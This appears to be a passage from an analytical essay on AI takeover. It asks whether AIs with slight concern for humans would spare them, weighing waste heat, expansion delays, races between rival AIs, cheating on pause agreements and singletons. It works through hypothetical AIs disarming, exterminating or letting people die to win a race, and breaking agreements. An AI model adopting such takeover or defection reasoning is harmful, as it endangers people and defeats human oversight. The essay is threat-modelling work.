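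In that case, the argument has to rest on strategy. An AI that cares slightly about people would let them die because it believes a rival would otherwise overtake it. If that belief were wrong, it would let people die for nothing. A slow decline in AIs' concern for people under selection requires no such belief, so reassuring them about rivals would not stop it.

An AI might also see that it was going to lose and keep its commitment anyway. In the scarcity trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave away energy that it needed to survive, which is weak evidence for this. Models facing the same shortage behaved in opposite ways, probably because their developers had trained them differently. In a short race, AIs' starting values could therefore matter far more than the values that selection would eventually produce.

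The experiments proposed in earlier sections could separate these effects. In them, AI agents compete for resources while some help a party that can't repay them. Researchers could tell half the groups how the competition works and what their rivals spend, and withhold this from the other half, as Pilgrim and colleagues did. If the informed agents stopped helping in the first round, anticipation would be the cause. If helping faded over many rounds among the uninformed agents, and faster than in a control group with random removals, selection would be the cause. If the informed agents kept helping while they lost ground, a short race among AIs like them might not lead them to abandon people, though a long one still could.

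## What it would cost an AI to spare humans

Whether an AI would lose a race by protecting people depends partly on how much protecting them would slow its growth. Most of the slowdown would come from keeping the AI's own industry from making Earth unlivable.

### How industry would kill people

Waste heat is the easiest of the dangers to estimate. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, even if it comes from a clean source such as nuclear fusion. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that people's energy use now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have released add 2.7 watts, so waste heat hardly matters yet. The eventual warming from it is

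warming = T × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

T is Earth's current average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, and F is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. The last three columns follow from the formula, assuming the energy doesn't come from sunlight falling on Earth.

| Warming | What could happen | Energy use compared with today | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if energy use doubles monthly |
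|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Ecosystems collapse worldwide | 500 times | 310 years | 9 months |
| 12°C | Large areas become too hot for humans | 1,000 times | 350 years | 10 months |
| 42°C | Earth starts to lose its oceans | 4,300 times | 420 years | 12 months |

Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800. If it doubled every month instead, the last danger would come only three months after the first, although the oceans would take some years to warm fully. Solar panels on the ground would heat the planet less than reactors of the same power. Ideal panels would add about 30% as much heat, because their extra heat comes only from light that the ground would otherwise reflect.

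An AI could also freeze Earth by surrounding the Sun with collectors that block the sunlight. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, as *on eating the sun* points out, so an expanding AI would probably want it early. Machines might burn forests for fuel, or take Earth apart for materials, as Armstrong and Sandberg's design does with Mercury.

An AI that doesn't care about humans has no reason to avoid any of this. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that such an AI would burn Earth's living things for energy as well as using the Sun, as long as burning them yielded more energy than collecting them took. Soares recalls, without having rechecked it, that burning a square metre of them yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that held everywhere, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much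 energy as the Sun puts out in 0.0004 seconds. The gain is tiny, but an indifferent AI would lose nothing it values by taking it.

### The price of a delay

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's September 2025 notes, thinks that sparing people would mainly delay an AI's expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. That delay accounts for most of the loss, which he puts at well under a billionth of what the AI could otherwise gain, or perhaps a trillionth if people survived only as uploads. Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, had earlier guessed that AIs would gain between a billionth and a trillionth by killing people. He also expected a delay closer to a month than a year, and thought that the very sudden growth MIRI's researchers expect would shorten it to hours or days.

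Astronomy supports these fractions. The universe's expansion carries galaxies out of reach, and Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that a civilization loses about one part in five billion of what it could reach for each year it delays. The proportion is nearly the same at any travel speed from 2% to 100% of light speed. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion. A billionth is equivalent to five years of delay, so Greenblatt's estimate would hold even if the delay were much longer than the month he gives. A trillionth is equivalent to less than two days.

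In the discussion below his notes, Greenblatt also estimated the delay from preserving Earth itself. Applying Ord's figure to his delay estimates gives a rough measure of what an AI would give up under each option.

| What the AI keeps | Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with most industry growing in space | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Probably under 1 in 5 billion |
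| People in shelters | Very likely under 1 year, probably under 1 month | Probably under 1 in 60 billion |
| People as uploads only | Under 2 days, if a trillionth is right | About 1 in a trillion |

Uploading people might set an AI back almost as much as sheltering them. The AI would have to round people up first in either case, and Greenblatt said in the same discussion that the two delays seem comparable. To lose only a trillionth, the AI would have to find and scan eight billion people while pausing its growth for less than two days.

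In Greenblatt's plan for shelters, the AI expands at full speed until it has enough industry to build them. It then pauses expansion as necessary while it moves people in, and improves the shelters later. Moving everyone in a month would mean about 270 million people a day, roughly 20 times as many as airlines carry. An AI with hundreds of times today's industrial capacity might manage that, and it could do much of the work without pausing expansion. But nobody has planned such a move in detail, so the one-month figure is a guess.

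An AI's loss from preserving Earth is harder to estimate. One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought an AI might lose a lot of time if it had to start from the Moon and Mercury instead of using Earth's materials. Engineers could narrow the estimate by working out how much industry must exist on Earth before factories in space can grow by themselves. If that industry would use much less than 500 times today's energy, the AI could move its growth off the planet before waste heat became dangerous, and might lose almost nothing. If it would use several thousand times today's energy, the AI would have to slow down or let Earth overheat.

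Looking after people would also use resources every year, but the amount would soon be tiny compared with what an AI takes in. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could live on 800 gigawatts. That is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Growing food under lamps might take a hundred times as much power, which is still very little. Leaving a gap in the AIs' solar collectors so that sunlight reaches Earth would use about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Greenblatt adds that even giving humans a whole star a few decades later would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of everything the AIs will have.

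An AI that spared people would therefore make most of the sacrifice once, near the start. If it also cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people, the sacrifice could be considerably larger, because it would have to keep whole ecosystems working.

### Guarding against people

Humans left alive could also threaten the AI. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could endanger the first. Killing everyone might be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this.

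An advanced AI would need few resources to watch humans. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another reader of Soares's post suggested that several superintelligent guards for each person would not use much more energy than the person's own body. Ten guards per person, each running on 100 watts, would need 8 terawatts, or about a 50-trillionth of the Sun's output.

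Getting people under control in the first place could take more time and resources. People would probably fight back if they saw that an AI's factories were about to make the planet unlivable, and they might stop the AI while it was still weak. If they failed, it might exterminate them so that they couldn't try again. On this view, an AI is unlikely to kill billions of people by accident and leave the rest alive. An AI that wanted to spare people would first have to disarm them without killing them, and the month's delay may not include the time that takes.

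Greenblatt's estimate avoids much of this problem because it assumes that AIs already hold effectively all the power. An AI in that position might disarm people quickly or persuade them to enter the shelters willingly. A weaker AI could find either much harder. It might kill people to make its takeover more likely to succeed, and a very slight wish to keep them alive probably wouldn't prevent that. But killing many people early could provoke a stronger response while the AI was still vulnerable.

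### How much an AI would pay

Even if sparing humans requires only a small sacrifice, an AI has to be willing to make it, and people disagree about what an AI that cared only slightly about humans would do. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might care slightly about people and still always prefer something else. By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars. An AI that compared people with everything it could do with those stars would have to care about people a great deal to accept the delay.

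Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of care, one that would lead an AI to give up a billionth of its resources for people however rich it became. He thinks humans often care in this way, since hardly anyone would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. But he accepts that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would not do this. Another reader thought it very unlikely that an advanced mind would judge a sacrifice by the fraction of its resources given up, because ignoring the actual amount would make it worse at many other things.

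Human behavior gives Greenblatt some support. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more to protect the environment or respect gods they doubt exist. But nobody has had to give up a quarter of a galaxy for these purposes, and AIs may not share this willingness.

An AI that set aside a fixed amount of resources for people might still choose something that takes less than keeping them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the AI's other preferences would distort its care for people. It might edit people until it liked them better, or digitize their minds to save matter. The amount of resources needed to keep people alive as they are would then be irrelevant, because the AI would be satisfied with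 a substitute.

Greenblatt later estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about humans, without outside incentives, to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping them alive. He thought it about 75% likely that other parties, such as aliens, would offer an AI enough in return to justify spending that much, provided the AI took such trades seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. One part in ten billion would allow a six-month delay, which, if his other estimates are right, would be enough for shelters but might not be enough to preserve Earth.

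In his original notes, Greenblatt guessed that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of that chance, AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition for 4, and killing during the takeover for about 5. He later raised his estimate for industrial expansion from a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people to a 35% chance of killing more than half, with about a 25% chance of something like extinction. Sparing people would delay an AI by just a month, which is a reason for optimism only about deaths from industrial expansion. An AI that wants people dead, or needs to kill them to win, would still kill them.

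### A small share of what?

All these amounts seem small because they are fractions of what AIs will own in the distant future. An AI that has only just taken power owns much less. The 8 terawatts for guards could be a tiny or a large share of its power supply, depending on how far its industry has grown.

| Power the AI controls | Watts | Share needed for the guards |
|---|---|---|
| All the energy people use today | 2 × 10¹³ | 40% |
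| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 25,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 in 50 trillion |
| The starlight of the reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 in 5 × 10³³ |

People need to be protected before the AI reaches the third row. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise argues that people could live well on relatively few resources, but it places the risk of extinction in a transitional period near the beginning.

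An AI without rivals can reasonably consider the whole future when deciding whether to accept a delay, even if protecting people takes a large share of its early income.

An AI with rivals has only a chance of owning that future. If a month's delay reduced its chance of winning everything from 25% to 24%, it would lose 1% of the whole future on average. That is 600 million times the one part in 60 billion that an AI without rivals would lose. Greenblatt and Christiano both estimate that an AI would lose little by sparing humans, but they treat competition between AIs as a case where this might not protect people. Their estimates apply to a competing AI only if the delay wouldn't reduce its share of the future, for example because its lead is too large to lose or its rivals have to wait as well.

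## When a small cost decides a race between AIs

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely cause is conflict among powerful AIs. He argues that growing a couple of days faster can win one contender a much larger share of the total, even though it gains a whole society almost nothing in the long run. Greenblatt gives a similar warning about an industrial race in Redwood Research's notes, but it applies only if the AIs can't coordinate and keeping people alive would take a large share of one AI's resources.

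Soares, whom Christiano was answering, doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If several AIs do keep competing, the outcome depends on how far one of them falls behind by sparing people. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt calculates this. The three simple models below are separate calculations with their own assumptions, not forecasts by either writer.

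### A single delay

Suppose two AIs are the same size, reinvest everything and double in the same fixed time. One stops growing for a while to protect people, then carries on at its old rate. From then on,

relative size = 2^(−delay / doubling time)

If the two later divide something in proportion to their size, the AI that paused gets these shares:

| Doubling time | After a 3-day delay | After a 1-month delay | After a 1-year delay |
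|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49.9% | 48.6% | 33% |
| 6 months | 49.7% | 47% | 20% |
| 1 month | 48% | 33% | 0.02% |
| 2 weeks | 46% | 18% | 1 part in 70 million |
| 1 week | 43% | 5% | Less than 1 part in a million billion |

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies the same calculation to countries. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. The ratio stays at four once both are growing at the same rate.

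On these figures, a delay of a couple of days matters much less than Christiano suggests, unless industry doubles within about a week or the larger AI takes more than its proportional share. A war could realistically produce that kind of disproportionate outcome. Suppose an AI twice the size of its rival wins with odds of about 1,000 to 1, and the odds change smoothly with size. If industry doubles every year, a one-month delay then cuts an AI's chance of winning from 50% to 36%.

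Even the smaller losses in the top row are far more than an AI that cared only slightly would accept. With a one-year doubling time, a month's delay loses the AI 2.9% of what it would otherwise have got. An AI willing to give up a thousandth would pause for about a day, and one willing to give up a billionth would pause for less than a tenth of a second. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that AIs would give up more than a thousandth for people, and that this much care would probably overcome the problems that make slighter care fail. Between evenly matched rivals, an AI would have to be willing to give up a good deal more than a thousandth.

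Rivals are rarely exactly equal, though. If an AI starts with 60% of the total and its only rival has 40%, it can stop growing for seven months before the rival catches up at a one-year doubling time, or for 18 days at a one-month doubling time. Even an enormous lead doesn't last long against a rival that doubles monthly. In an extreme case from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a company with $1 trillion of factories and machines doubles them every month. After nine months it has more than the $400 trillion held by everyone else, if they have barely grown in the meantime.

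### When the gap grows or closes

Growth might also speed up as an AI gets bigger, since a larger AI can do more research and build more robots. Forethought uses a formula in which growth accelerates this way and an early lead keeps widening. Suppose the two AIs follow this formula, and one pauses for a month at the start, when both are growing at a rate that would double their size in a year. By the time its rival has grown tenfold, the AI that paused is 63% as large as the rival. By the time the rival has grown a hundredfold, it is only 15% as large. The gap widens because the AI that paused stays one month behind while its rival grows more each month.

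Copying would keep the gap smaller. If the AI that paused can adopt its rival's new methods as soon as they appear, both grow at the same rate on any given date, and the gap stays the size it was when the pause ended. Forethought is most unsure about this part of its argument, since a leader would have to stop its discoveries from leaking through sales, spies and hacking. Trade also helps the AI that is behind, because its growth then depends partly on the size of its trading partners.

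The gap can even close if both AIs run out of new technology to discover and local resources to use, because the leader then stops growing and the laggard catches up a month later. Forethought points out that a leader can prevent this by taking unclaimed resources in space while it is still ahead. So a temporary delay causes a permanent loss only if the AIs divide up something valuable before the gap closes.

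### How fast industry could double

Binder gives the most detailed estimates of doubling times, using US government tables that show what each industry buys from every other. With full automation and 2017 production methods, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would take 20 months to double. One that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years at today's production costs.

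The first doublings would be slower, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools and robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. A reader of the longer series *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips might hold growth back, since chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that they make up only a small part of the equipment needed, so the economy could spare the resources to build extra ones, but had not studied the question in detail.

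A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows production methods to change and estimates that the economy would double every four to eight months. It uses only technology that exists now or existed at some point since 1947. Robots don't need offices or driver's cabs. They also make labor cheap, so older methods that used more workers and less machinery become attractive again. When the economy doubles every year, cheap machines that wear out quickly make sense, because most of what a 30-year machine produces comes too late to matter.

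Going much faster is difficult because new factories take time to build. In the series' simplest model,

growth rate = r × e^(−growth rate × lag)

where r is how fast the economy would grow if new equipment started working immediately. If r is 200% a year and the lag is three months, output doubles every 5.9 months. Making the equipment ten times as productive reduces this only to 1.6 months. Doubling in a few weeks therefore requires much faster construction as well as better machines.

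Smaller machines might allow this. Another reader of the series calculated that most industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size, and estimated that a miniature economy would double in about five weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling, and list atomically precise manufacturing as the last of three phases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses fruit flies, whose numbers can double within days, to gauge the fastest that industry might ever grow. It doesn't confidently predict such speeds, and notes that industry, unlike fruit flies, has to obtain planning approval.

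The estimates based on real factories therefore run from about four months to two years. In that range, an AI that paused for a month would keep a 46% to 49% share against an equal rival. Shares as low as a third or a fifth require technology that nobody has built, though an AI capable of taking over might be able to invent it.

### Fixed upkeep

The second model covers yearly upkeep. Suppose an AI's capital K grows at a rate g, and the AI spends a fixed amount c each year on people. Compared with an AI that spends nothing, it ends up permanently smaller by

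fractional loss = c / (gK)

where K is its capital when the spending starts. If the upkeep takes 1% of the AI's growth at that point, the AI ends up 1% smaller. It doesn't lose another 1% every year, because the same spending becomes a smaller and smaller part of its income. Half of the loss comes from the first doubling time and a quarter from the next.

The loss is therefore much smaller if the duty starts late. A duty that takes 1% at the start takes only about 0.001% if it begins ten doublings later. But if upkeep exceeds the AI's growth at the start, the AI shrinks and drops out of the race.

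An AI that gave people a fixed percentage of its growth instead would keep falling behind. Growing from today's world energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings. If an AI gave up 1% of its growth rate throughout that growth, it would end up 74% as large as a rival that gave up nothing. An AI in a race would do much better to promise people a fixed amount of food and power than a share of its growth.

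People may not need an AI's support early on, because they can already feed themselves. Industry that started at today's energy use could double about nine times before its waste heat alone caused ecosystems to collapse, according to the estimates given earlier. By then, guards that would have used 40% of the AI's power at the start would use less than 0.1%. The AI can wait that long only if, in the meantime, it doesn't take people's farmland or poison their water, and people don't threaten it.

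A complete pause in growth doesn't become a smaller setback in this way. A one-month pause leaves an AI a month behind whether it happens at the first doubling or the thirtieth. A larger AI might need a shorter pause, though. If it stops because its factories are busy building shelters, twice as many factories could finish the job in half the time. More factories wouldn't shorten the pause if it stops because the oceans are getting too hot.

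### First-come claims

Neither model so far covers a race in which the first to arrive keeps everything. Suppose two AIs send probes to distant stars at almost the speed of light, and one launches a month after the other. All the probes work, and whichever AI lands first at a star owns it.

If the AIs start from places 10 light-years apart, the late one loses very little. It still reaches a star first whenever it is more than a light-month closer than its rival. For targets much farther away than 10 light-years and spread evenly in all directions,

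late AI's share = ½ × (1 − delay in years / separation in light-years)

A one-month delay leaves it with 49.6%, and a one-year delay with 45%. It loses everything only if it launches ten years late.

If both AIs start from the same place, the one that launches a month late reaches every star a month after its rival and gets nothing. Spreading out a little beforehand doesn't help much. If they launch from opposite sides of Earth, the late one can reach some stars first only if its delay is less than about 0.04 seconds, the time light takes to cross Earth's diameter. With one AI on Earth and the other at Neptune, the limit is about four hours. Shulman's two neighboring civilizations could fall slightly behind without losing everything partly because they started from separate homes, which AIs built on Earth would not have.

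This all-or-nothing result depends on the rule about landing. If the late probe can also land at the star and start building, the delay model applies again there. With a one-year doubling time, the late AI could eventually hold 48.6% of the star's resources. It would get almost nothing if machines doubled every day, or if the first to arrive destroyed anything that landed later.

The late AI might also catch up on the way. On a flight of 100,000 light-years at 99% of light speed, its probes could make up a month by increasing their speed by less than a millionth of light speed, which takes about 0.005% more energy per probe. On the much shorter flight to the nearest star, at 80% of light speed, making up a month would take about 8% more energy.

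Its rival could also spend more on speed, so resources matter again. Sandberg finds that when two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer group gets every target it wants. Suppose the richer AI turns 1% of its mass into probes and burns the rest to launch them. By his formula, if an AI with half as much mass sends the same probes, they reach the far side of the galaxy 15 years later. If AIs double their resources every month, one that pauses for a month could therefore lose nearly all the stars, even though it would still have a third of the resources at home.

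The poorer AI may still reach some targets first. It could concentrate on a few good targets and send faster probes there, which works if its rival doesn't find out. If both AIs' probes already travel at the physical speed limit, the launch date decides who arrives first, unless a probe fails.

### How little the first probes need

An AI might claim stars while sparing people, because the first probes need few resources. The lighter version of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-powered probe weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel for slowing down. If half the energy is wasted, launching one at 80% of light speed takes about three years of the world's present energy use, or about five millionths of a second of the Sun's output. An AI using 500 times today's energy, roughly the point at which waste heat would threaten ecosystems, could launch one every two days. If it could make antimatter for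 the braking rockets, launching a 5-kilogram probe at 99% of light speed would take less than four days of today's energy use.

The AI also doesn't have to decide what to do about people before it launches. As in Shulman's proposal, the probes could carry instructions to obey orders sent later. The AI could launch its first probes on schedule and then slow down its industry on Earth. It would lose a month of growth at home, but its probes wouldn't reach other stars a month late.

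This works well for nearby stars but less well for distant ones, because a faster probe has more time to overtake a slower one on a longer trip. A probe traveling at 99% of light speed can leave a year after one traveling at 80% and still reach the nearest star at about the same time. For a star 100 light-years away, it can leave 24 years later, and for the Andromeda galaxy, about 600,000 years later. An early claim on another galaxy is therefore secure only if the first probes travel close to the highest possible speed.

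The large launches would also come long after the danger to Earth. Launching to every reachable galaxy would take six hours with the Sun's whole output, but more than a million years with only as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth. To capture most of the Sun's output, an AI has to build an enormous number of solar collectors. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury and take the planet apart in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four. If an AI stops all growth for a month before or during this work, its large launches will also be a month late.

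An AI that spares people can avoid a long delay if it has already moved enough industry into space. The factories there can keep growing while those on Earth stop, so protecting people barely delays the launches. How much the AI loses by sparing people may depend less on the total length of the delay than on whether it has to stop all its factories or only those on Earth.

### Which model fits which stage

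A race between AIs would probably pass through several stages, and the same month would matter more in some than in others.

| Stage | Model that fits best | What a month's delay does |
|---|---|---|
| Industry grows on Earth | Single delay, with upkeep at its heaviest | Leaves the AI a few percent smaller at a one-year doubling time |
| Industry spreads through the solar system | Single delay, made permanent as AIs claim materials and sunlight | Could reduce its share to a third or less if growth has become very fast |
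| Probes leave for the stars | First-come claims from a shared origin | Could lose it nearly every star it hasn't already claimed |
| Waves from different stars meet | First-come claims from separate origins | Loses it very little |
| AIs live on what they own | Fixed upkeep | Hardly matters, and looking after people takes a negligible share |

The solar system looks like the most dangerous stage for an AI that falls behind, because AIs may be growing fastest there while dividing up limited resources. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* models a race to surround the Sun with collectors made from asteroids, in which a small head start gives the leader about five times as much energy near the end. An AI could also block a rival's sunlight by building closer to the Sun. A competitor that started four years late would need about 80 times the leader's original investment to catch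 up, or $40 billion to match $500 million. A reader replied that a one-year gap would be decisive, so no faction with the technology would let one open up.

Besides the study of space factories suggested earlier, engineers could time how long an automated factory takes to build a working copy of itself, including the power supply and chips. The result would do much to settle whether sparing people could change which AI wins. If copying takes about a year and growth can move into space early, an AI that spares people should stay within a few percent of an equal rival, and premise 8 mostly fails outside a winner-takes-all contest. If copying takes two weeks and all growth has to stop for a month, an AI that spares people keeps less than a fifth of the total, unless its rivals agree to stop too.

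## Whether rival AIs would share the cost or fight

Sparing humans puts an AI behind only if its rivals keep growing while it waits. Suppose two equal AIs double their resources every two weeks, and sparing humans means stopping all growth for a month. If both stop, or neither does, each ends up with half the total. If only one stops, it ends up with 18%, by the share formula in the previous section. The table shows one AI's share in each case.

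| | Its rival spares humans | Its rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It spares humans | 50% | 18% |
| It doesn't | 82% | 50% |

The AI gets 32 percentage points more by carrying on than by stopping, whatever its rival does. If each AI would give up only a billionth of its resources to save people, neither stops, and people die even though both AIs would have preferred them to live. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

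A binding agreement to stop together would get them out of it. Each AI would keep its half, minus only about one part in 60 billion of that half, by Ord's figures for a month's delay. An AI willing to give up a billionth would accept this loss, which is 60 times smaller. Acting alone, the same AI would have to give up 64% of what it could otherwise have had. The agreement therefore reduces how much an AI must care about humans to spare them by a factor of about 38 billion.

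AIs that valued people's survival at more than the 32 points would have a different problem. If two of them use the same planet, one AI's restraint may save nobody, because the other's factories alone can overheat Earth. Each AI would then stop only if it trusted the other to stop too. An ordinary promise might be enough, since neither would gain by breaking it. But if one AI's restraint were enough to save everyone, each would prefer that the other be the one to stop.

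More rivals make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose five equal AIs double every two weeks, and four of them pause for a month while one keeps growing. The holdout ends up with 53% of the total, and the others get 12% each instead of 20%. If the AIs doubled only once a year, the holdout would get 21%, which the others might tolerate. They could also ignore a very small holdout. Even with two-week doubling, an AI that starts with 1% of the total would have only about 4% after the month, though even a small AI might do something that kills people.

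### Races that nobody wants

Carlsmith distinguishes arms races from conflicts with a locust, which people often discuss as one problem. Both sides in an arms race would usually rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so they have a shared reason to stop. That shared reason is missing in a conflict with a locust, because the locust wants the race to continue.

In ForeCast's podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding races that nobody wants. He hopes a more advanced civilization will be better at bargaining, making commitments and seeing where a race is heading, though he admits this is easier said than done. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), which includes notes on a shorter version of Carlsmith's talk, describes the chance of such coordination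 as "not at all clear".

Two AIs that both care slightly about humans are in a race of this kind, but an AI facing a locust is not, because the locust won't return its restraint. The locust also has the stronger bargaining position in a dispute over burning resources, because waste hurts only agents that had other plans for the resources.

But a locust would lose much less from a month's pause than from leaving galaxies unburned. If the pause binds everyone equally, the locust keeps its half and loses one part in 60 billion of what it could eventually have consumed. A rival willing to give up a billionth for people could offer it nearly 60 times that loss in compensation. A locust that wants to consume as much as possible in the end should accept, but one that cares about consuming things *soon* might not, because no number of extra galaxies later would make up for the month's delay.

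The locust could also ask for far more than it was losing. Once it knows that a rival will give up resources to keep people alive, it has a reason to threaten those people. The rival might do best to compensate the locust for the delay and refuse anything more, but this works only if the locust believes the refusal.

An AI that cares about people at the level of a billionth has a better reason than a locust to sign the agreement, but it is hardly more trustworthy afterwards. Either would break the agreement as soon as it could gain by doing so, and cheating for the whole month is worth 32 points to the AI that cares slightly. Both therefore need watching.

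Carlsmith would rather stop locusts from appearing, or from becoming powerful enough to start a race. The kind of coordination that ends an arms race might also do this, if everyone acted before any locust had much power. But he is disturbed by what such coordination could involve, because limits on growth, reproduction or technology would give somebody a great deal of control over everyone else.

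### How quickly a cheat has to be caught

Suppose the two AIs agree to pause, one secretly keeps growing, and the other starts again as soon as it notices. If each AI doubles every two weeks when growing, the one that cheats gains the following:

| Time before the other AI notices | Cheat's final share | Gain over keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 51.2% | 2.5% |
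| 1 week | 58.6% | 17% |
| 1 month | 82% | 64% |

Fast detection makes cheating much less attractive, but it doesn't remove the temptation for an AI that cares at the level of a billionth. That would take something more, such as a penalty. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should pay a large deposit in advance, which they lose if they break its terms. For the AIs, the deposit would have to be worth more than the gain in the last column. An AI might well hand over 3% of its resources as security, but it would be much less willing to hand over two-thirds, and whoever held that much could become the most dangerous party.

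Somebody also has to hold the deposit. Assadi notes that cryptographic escrow services already work without a trusted institution, though mainly criminals use them now. These services can hold digital money, but two AIs close to war may want deposits of chips, power stations or territory, which no cryptographic system can hand over by itself.

Growth on this scale would be hard to hide, because an AI with infrared satellites could watch the waste heat from its rival's industry. An industry that doubles in two weeks produces about 5% more heat every day. A rival could still use the month to design better machines or prepare an attack, neither of which has to produce much heat. Monitoring therefore looks more promising for enforcing a pause in industry than for preventing a surprise war.

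### Bostrom's case for a single power

Bostrom doesn't think agreements between separate powers are enough. He thinks only a singleton could keep subsidizing minds that hold on to their hobbies and their consciousness, because a country that did so alone would lose ground to more productive neighbors. Selection would then act between countries instead of between individuals.

This could happen quickly if minds can copy themselves, and even sooner if countries that expect to lose drop the policy in advance. An agreement removes the reason to drop it early only if the powers expect the agreement to last. If they come to doubt that, they may all start preparing for its collapse, which makes collapse more likely.

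Bostrom thinks banning pure growers wouldn't solve the problem either. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. A society might have to forbid experiments and self-improvement to keep new growers from emerging, and he thinks such a static world would be undesirable. He does support narrower bans, such as laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

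*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists two powers that a singleton needs: the ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effective control over the main features of its domain. A singleton wouldn't have to be a dictatorship. It could leave most of life alone and let people try new things, because it would still be able to step in if something went badly wrong.

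A world government could arise without anybody planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI might in practice become one. Assadi compares this to the industrial revolution, which took Britain from about 1% of the world's output to about 15%. A similar acceleration starting from 15% could take a country to, say, 95%. But if several powers accelerated at almost the same time, none would end up in charge.

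Sparing humans may not require anything so ambitious. Bostrom asks what would protect uncompetitive values forever, against competitors that never stop. If most of the sacrifice is a single delay near the beginning, the AIs need an agreement that lasts only a month, or the few years it takes to move their industry into space. After that, looking after people takes so few resources that no rival would gain much advantage by refusing. People would still need somebody to stop others from seizing Earth, but one strong protector nearby might be enough, even if it didn't rule everything.

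### Agreements without a ruler, and safe borders

Assadi worries about a future that almost nobody would have chosen, but accepts that strong coordination between several powers, or a large and lasting advantage for defenders, could prevent it without a world government.

His best example of coordination is a fishing community in Alanya, Turkey, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s, its members prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. Fishers drew lots for a starting spot and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the good spots. They needed no police, because anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the fisher whose turn it was. Countries have also coordinated, on a larger scale, to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

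These cases suggest that rivals can cooperate when they meet every day for years and would gain fairly little by cheating once. They are weaker evidence about two AIs, either of which could gain a third of the universe from one successful cheat. Breaking the month into short steps would help. The AIs could agree to pause for one day, check each other and then renew the agreement, so that neither ever risked more than a day's growth.

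Assadi mentions the Andaman Islanders of the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering, as a possible case of defensive advantage. For a long time, nobody who might have displaced them had ships good enough to reach them. Powers in different groups of galaxies may eventually become just as isolated, because the expansion of the universe will cut these groups off from one another, though this will take tens of billions of years.

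A defensive advantage would make it safer for an AI that spares humans to fall behind. It might end up with 18% of the total and still keep that whole share. But even if it defended its borders perfectly, the people inside them could die, because a rival's waste heat would warm the whole planet. Defense protects people only if they live somewhere the rival's industry can't ruin from a distance.

Assadi uses his three conditions to calculate a minimum probability that competition leads to an outcome nobody chose. He multiplies the chances that each condition fails, given that the ones before it have failed. For example, if there is a 60% chance of no world government, then a 50% chance of no strong coordination, and then a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage, the minimum is 15%. If all three conditions were equally likely to hold, each would need a chance of more than 78% to bring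 the minimum below 1%. Assadi argues that dismissing the danger therefore takes a lot of confidence about the future. This minimum holds only if competition always leads to an unchosen outcome when all three conditions fail.

He also points out that even a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time that remains. That is a serious objection to relying on one for the far future, but a million years would be long enough for eight billion people trying to get through an industrial race.

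### Whether competing states can look after their citizens

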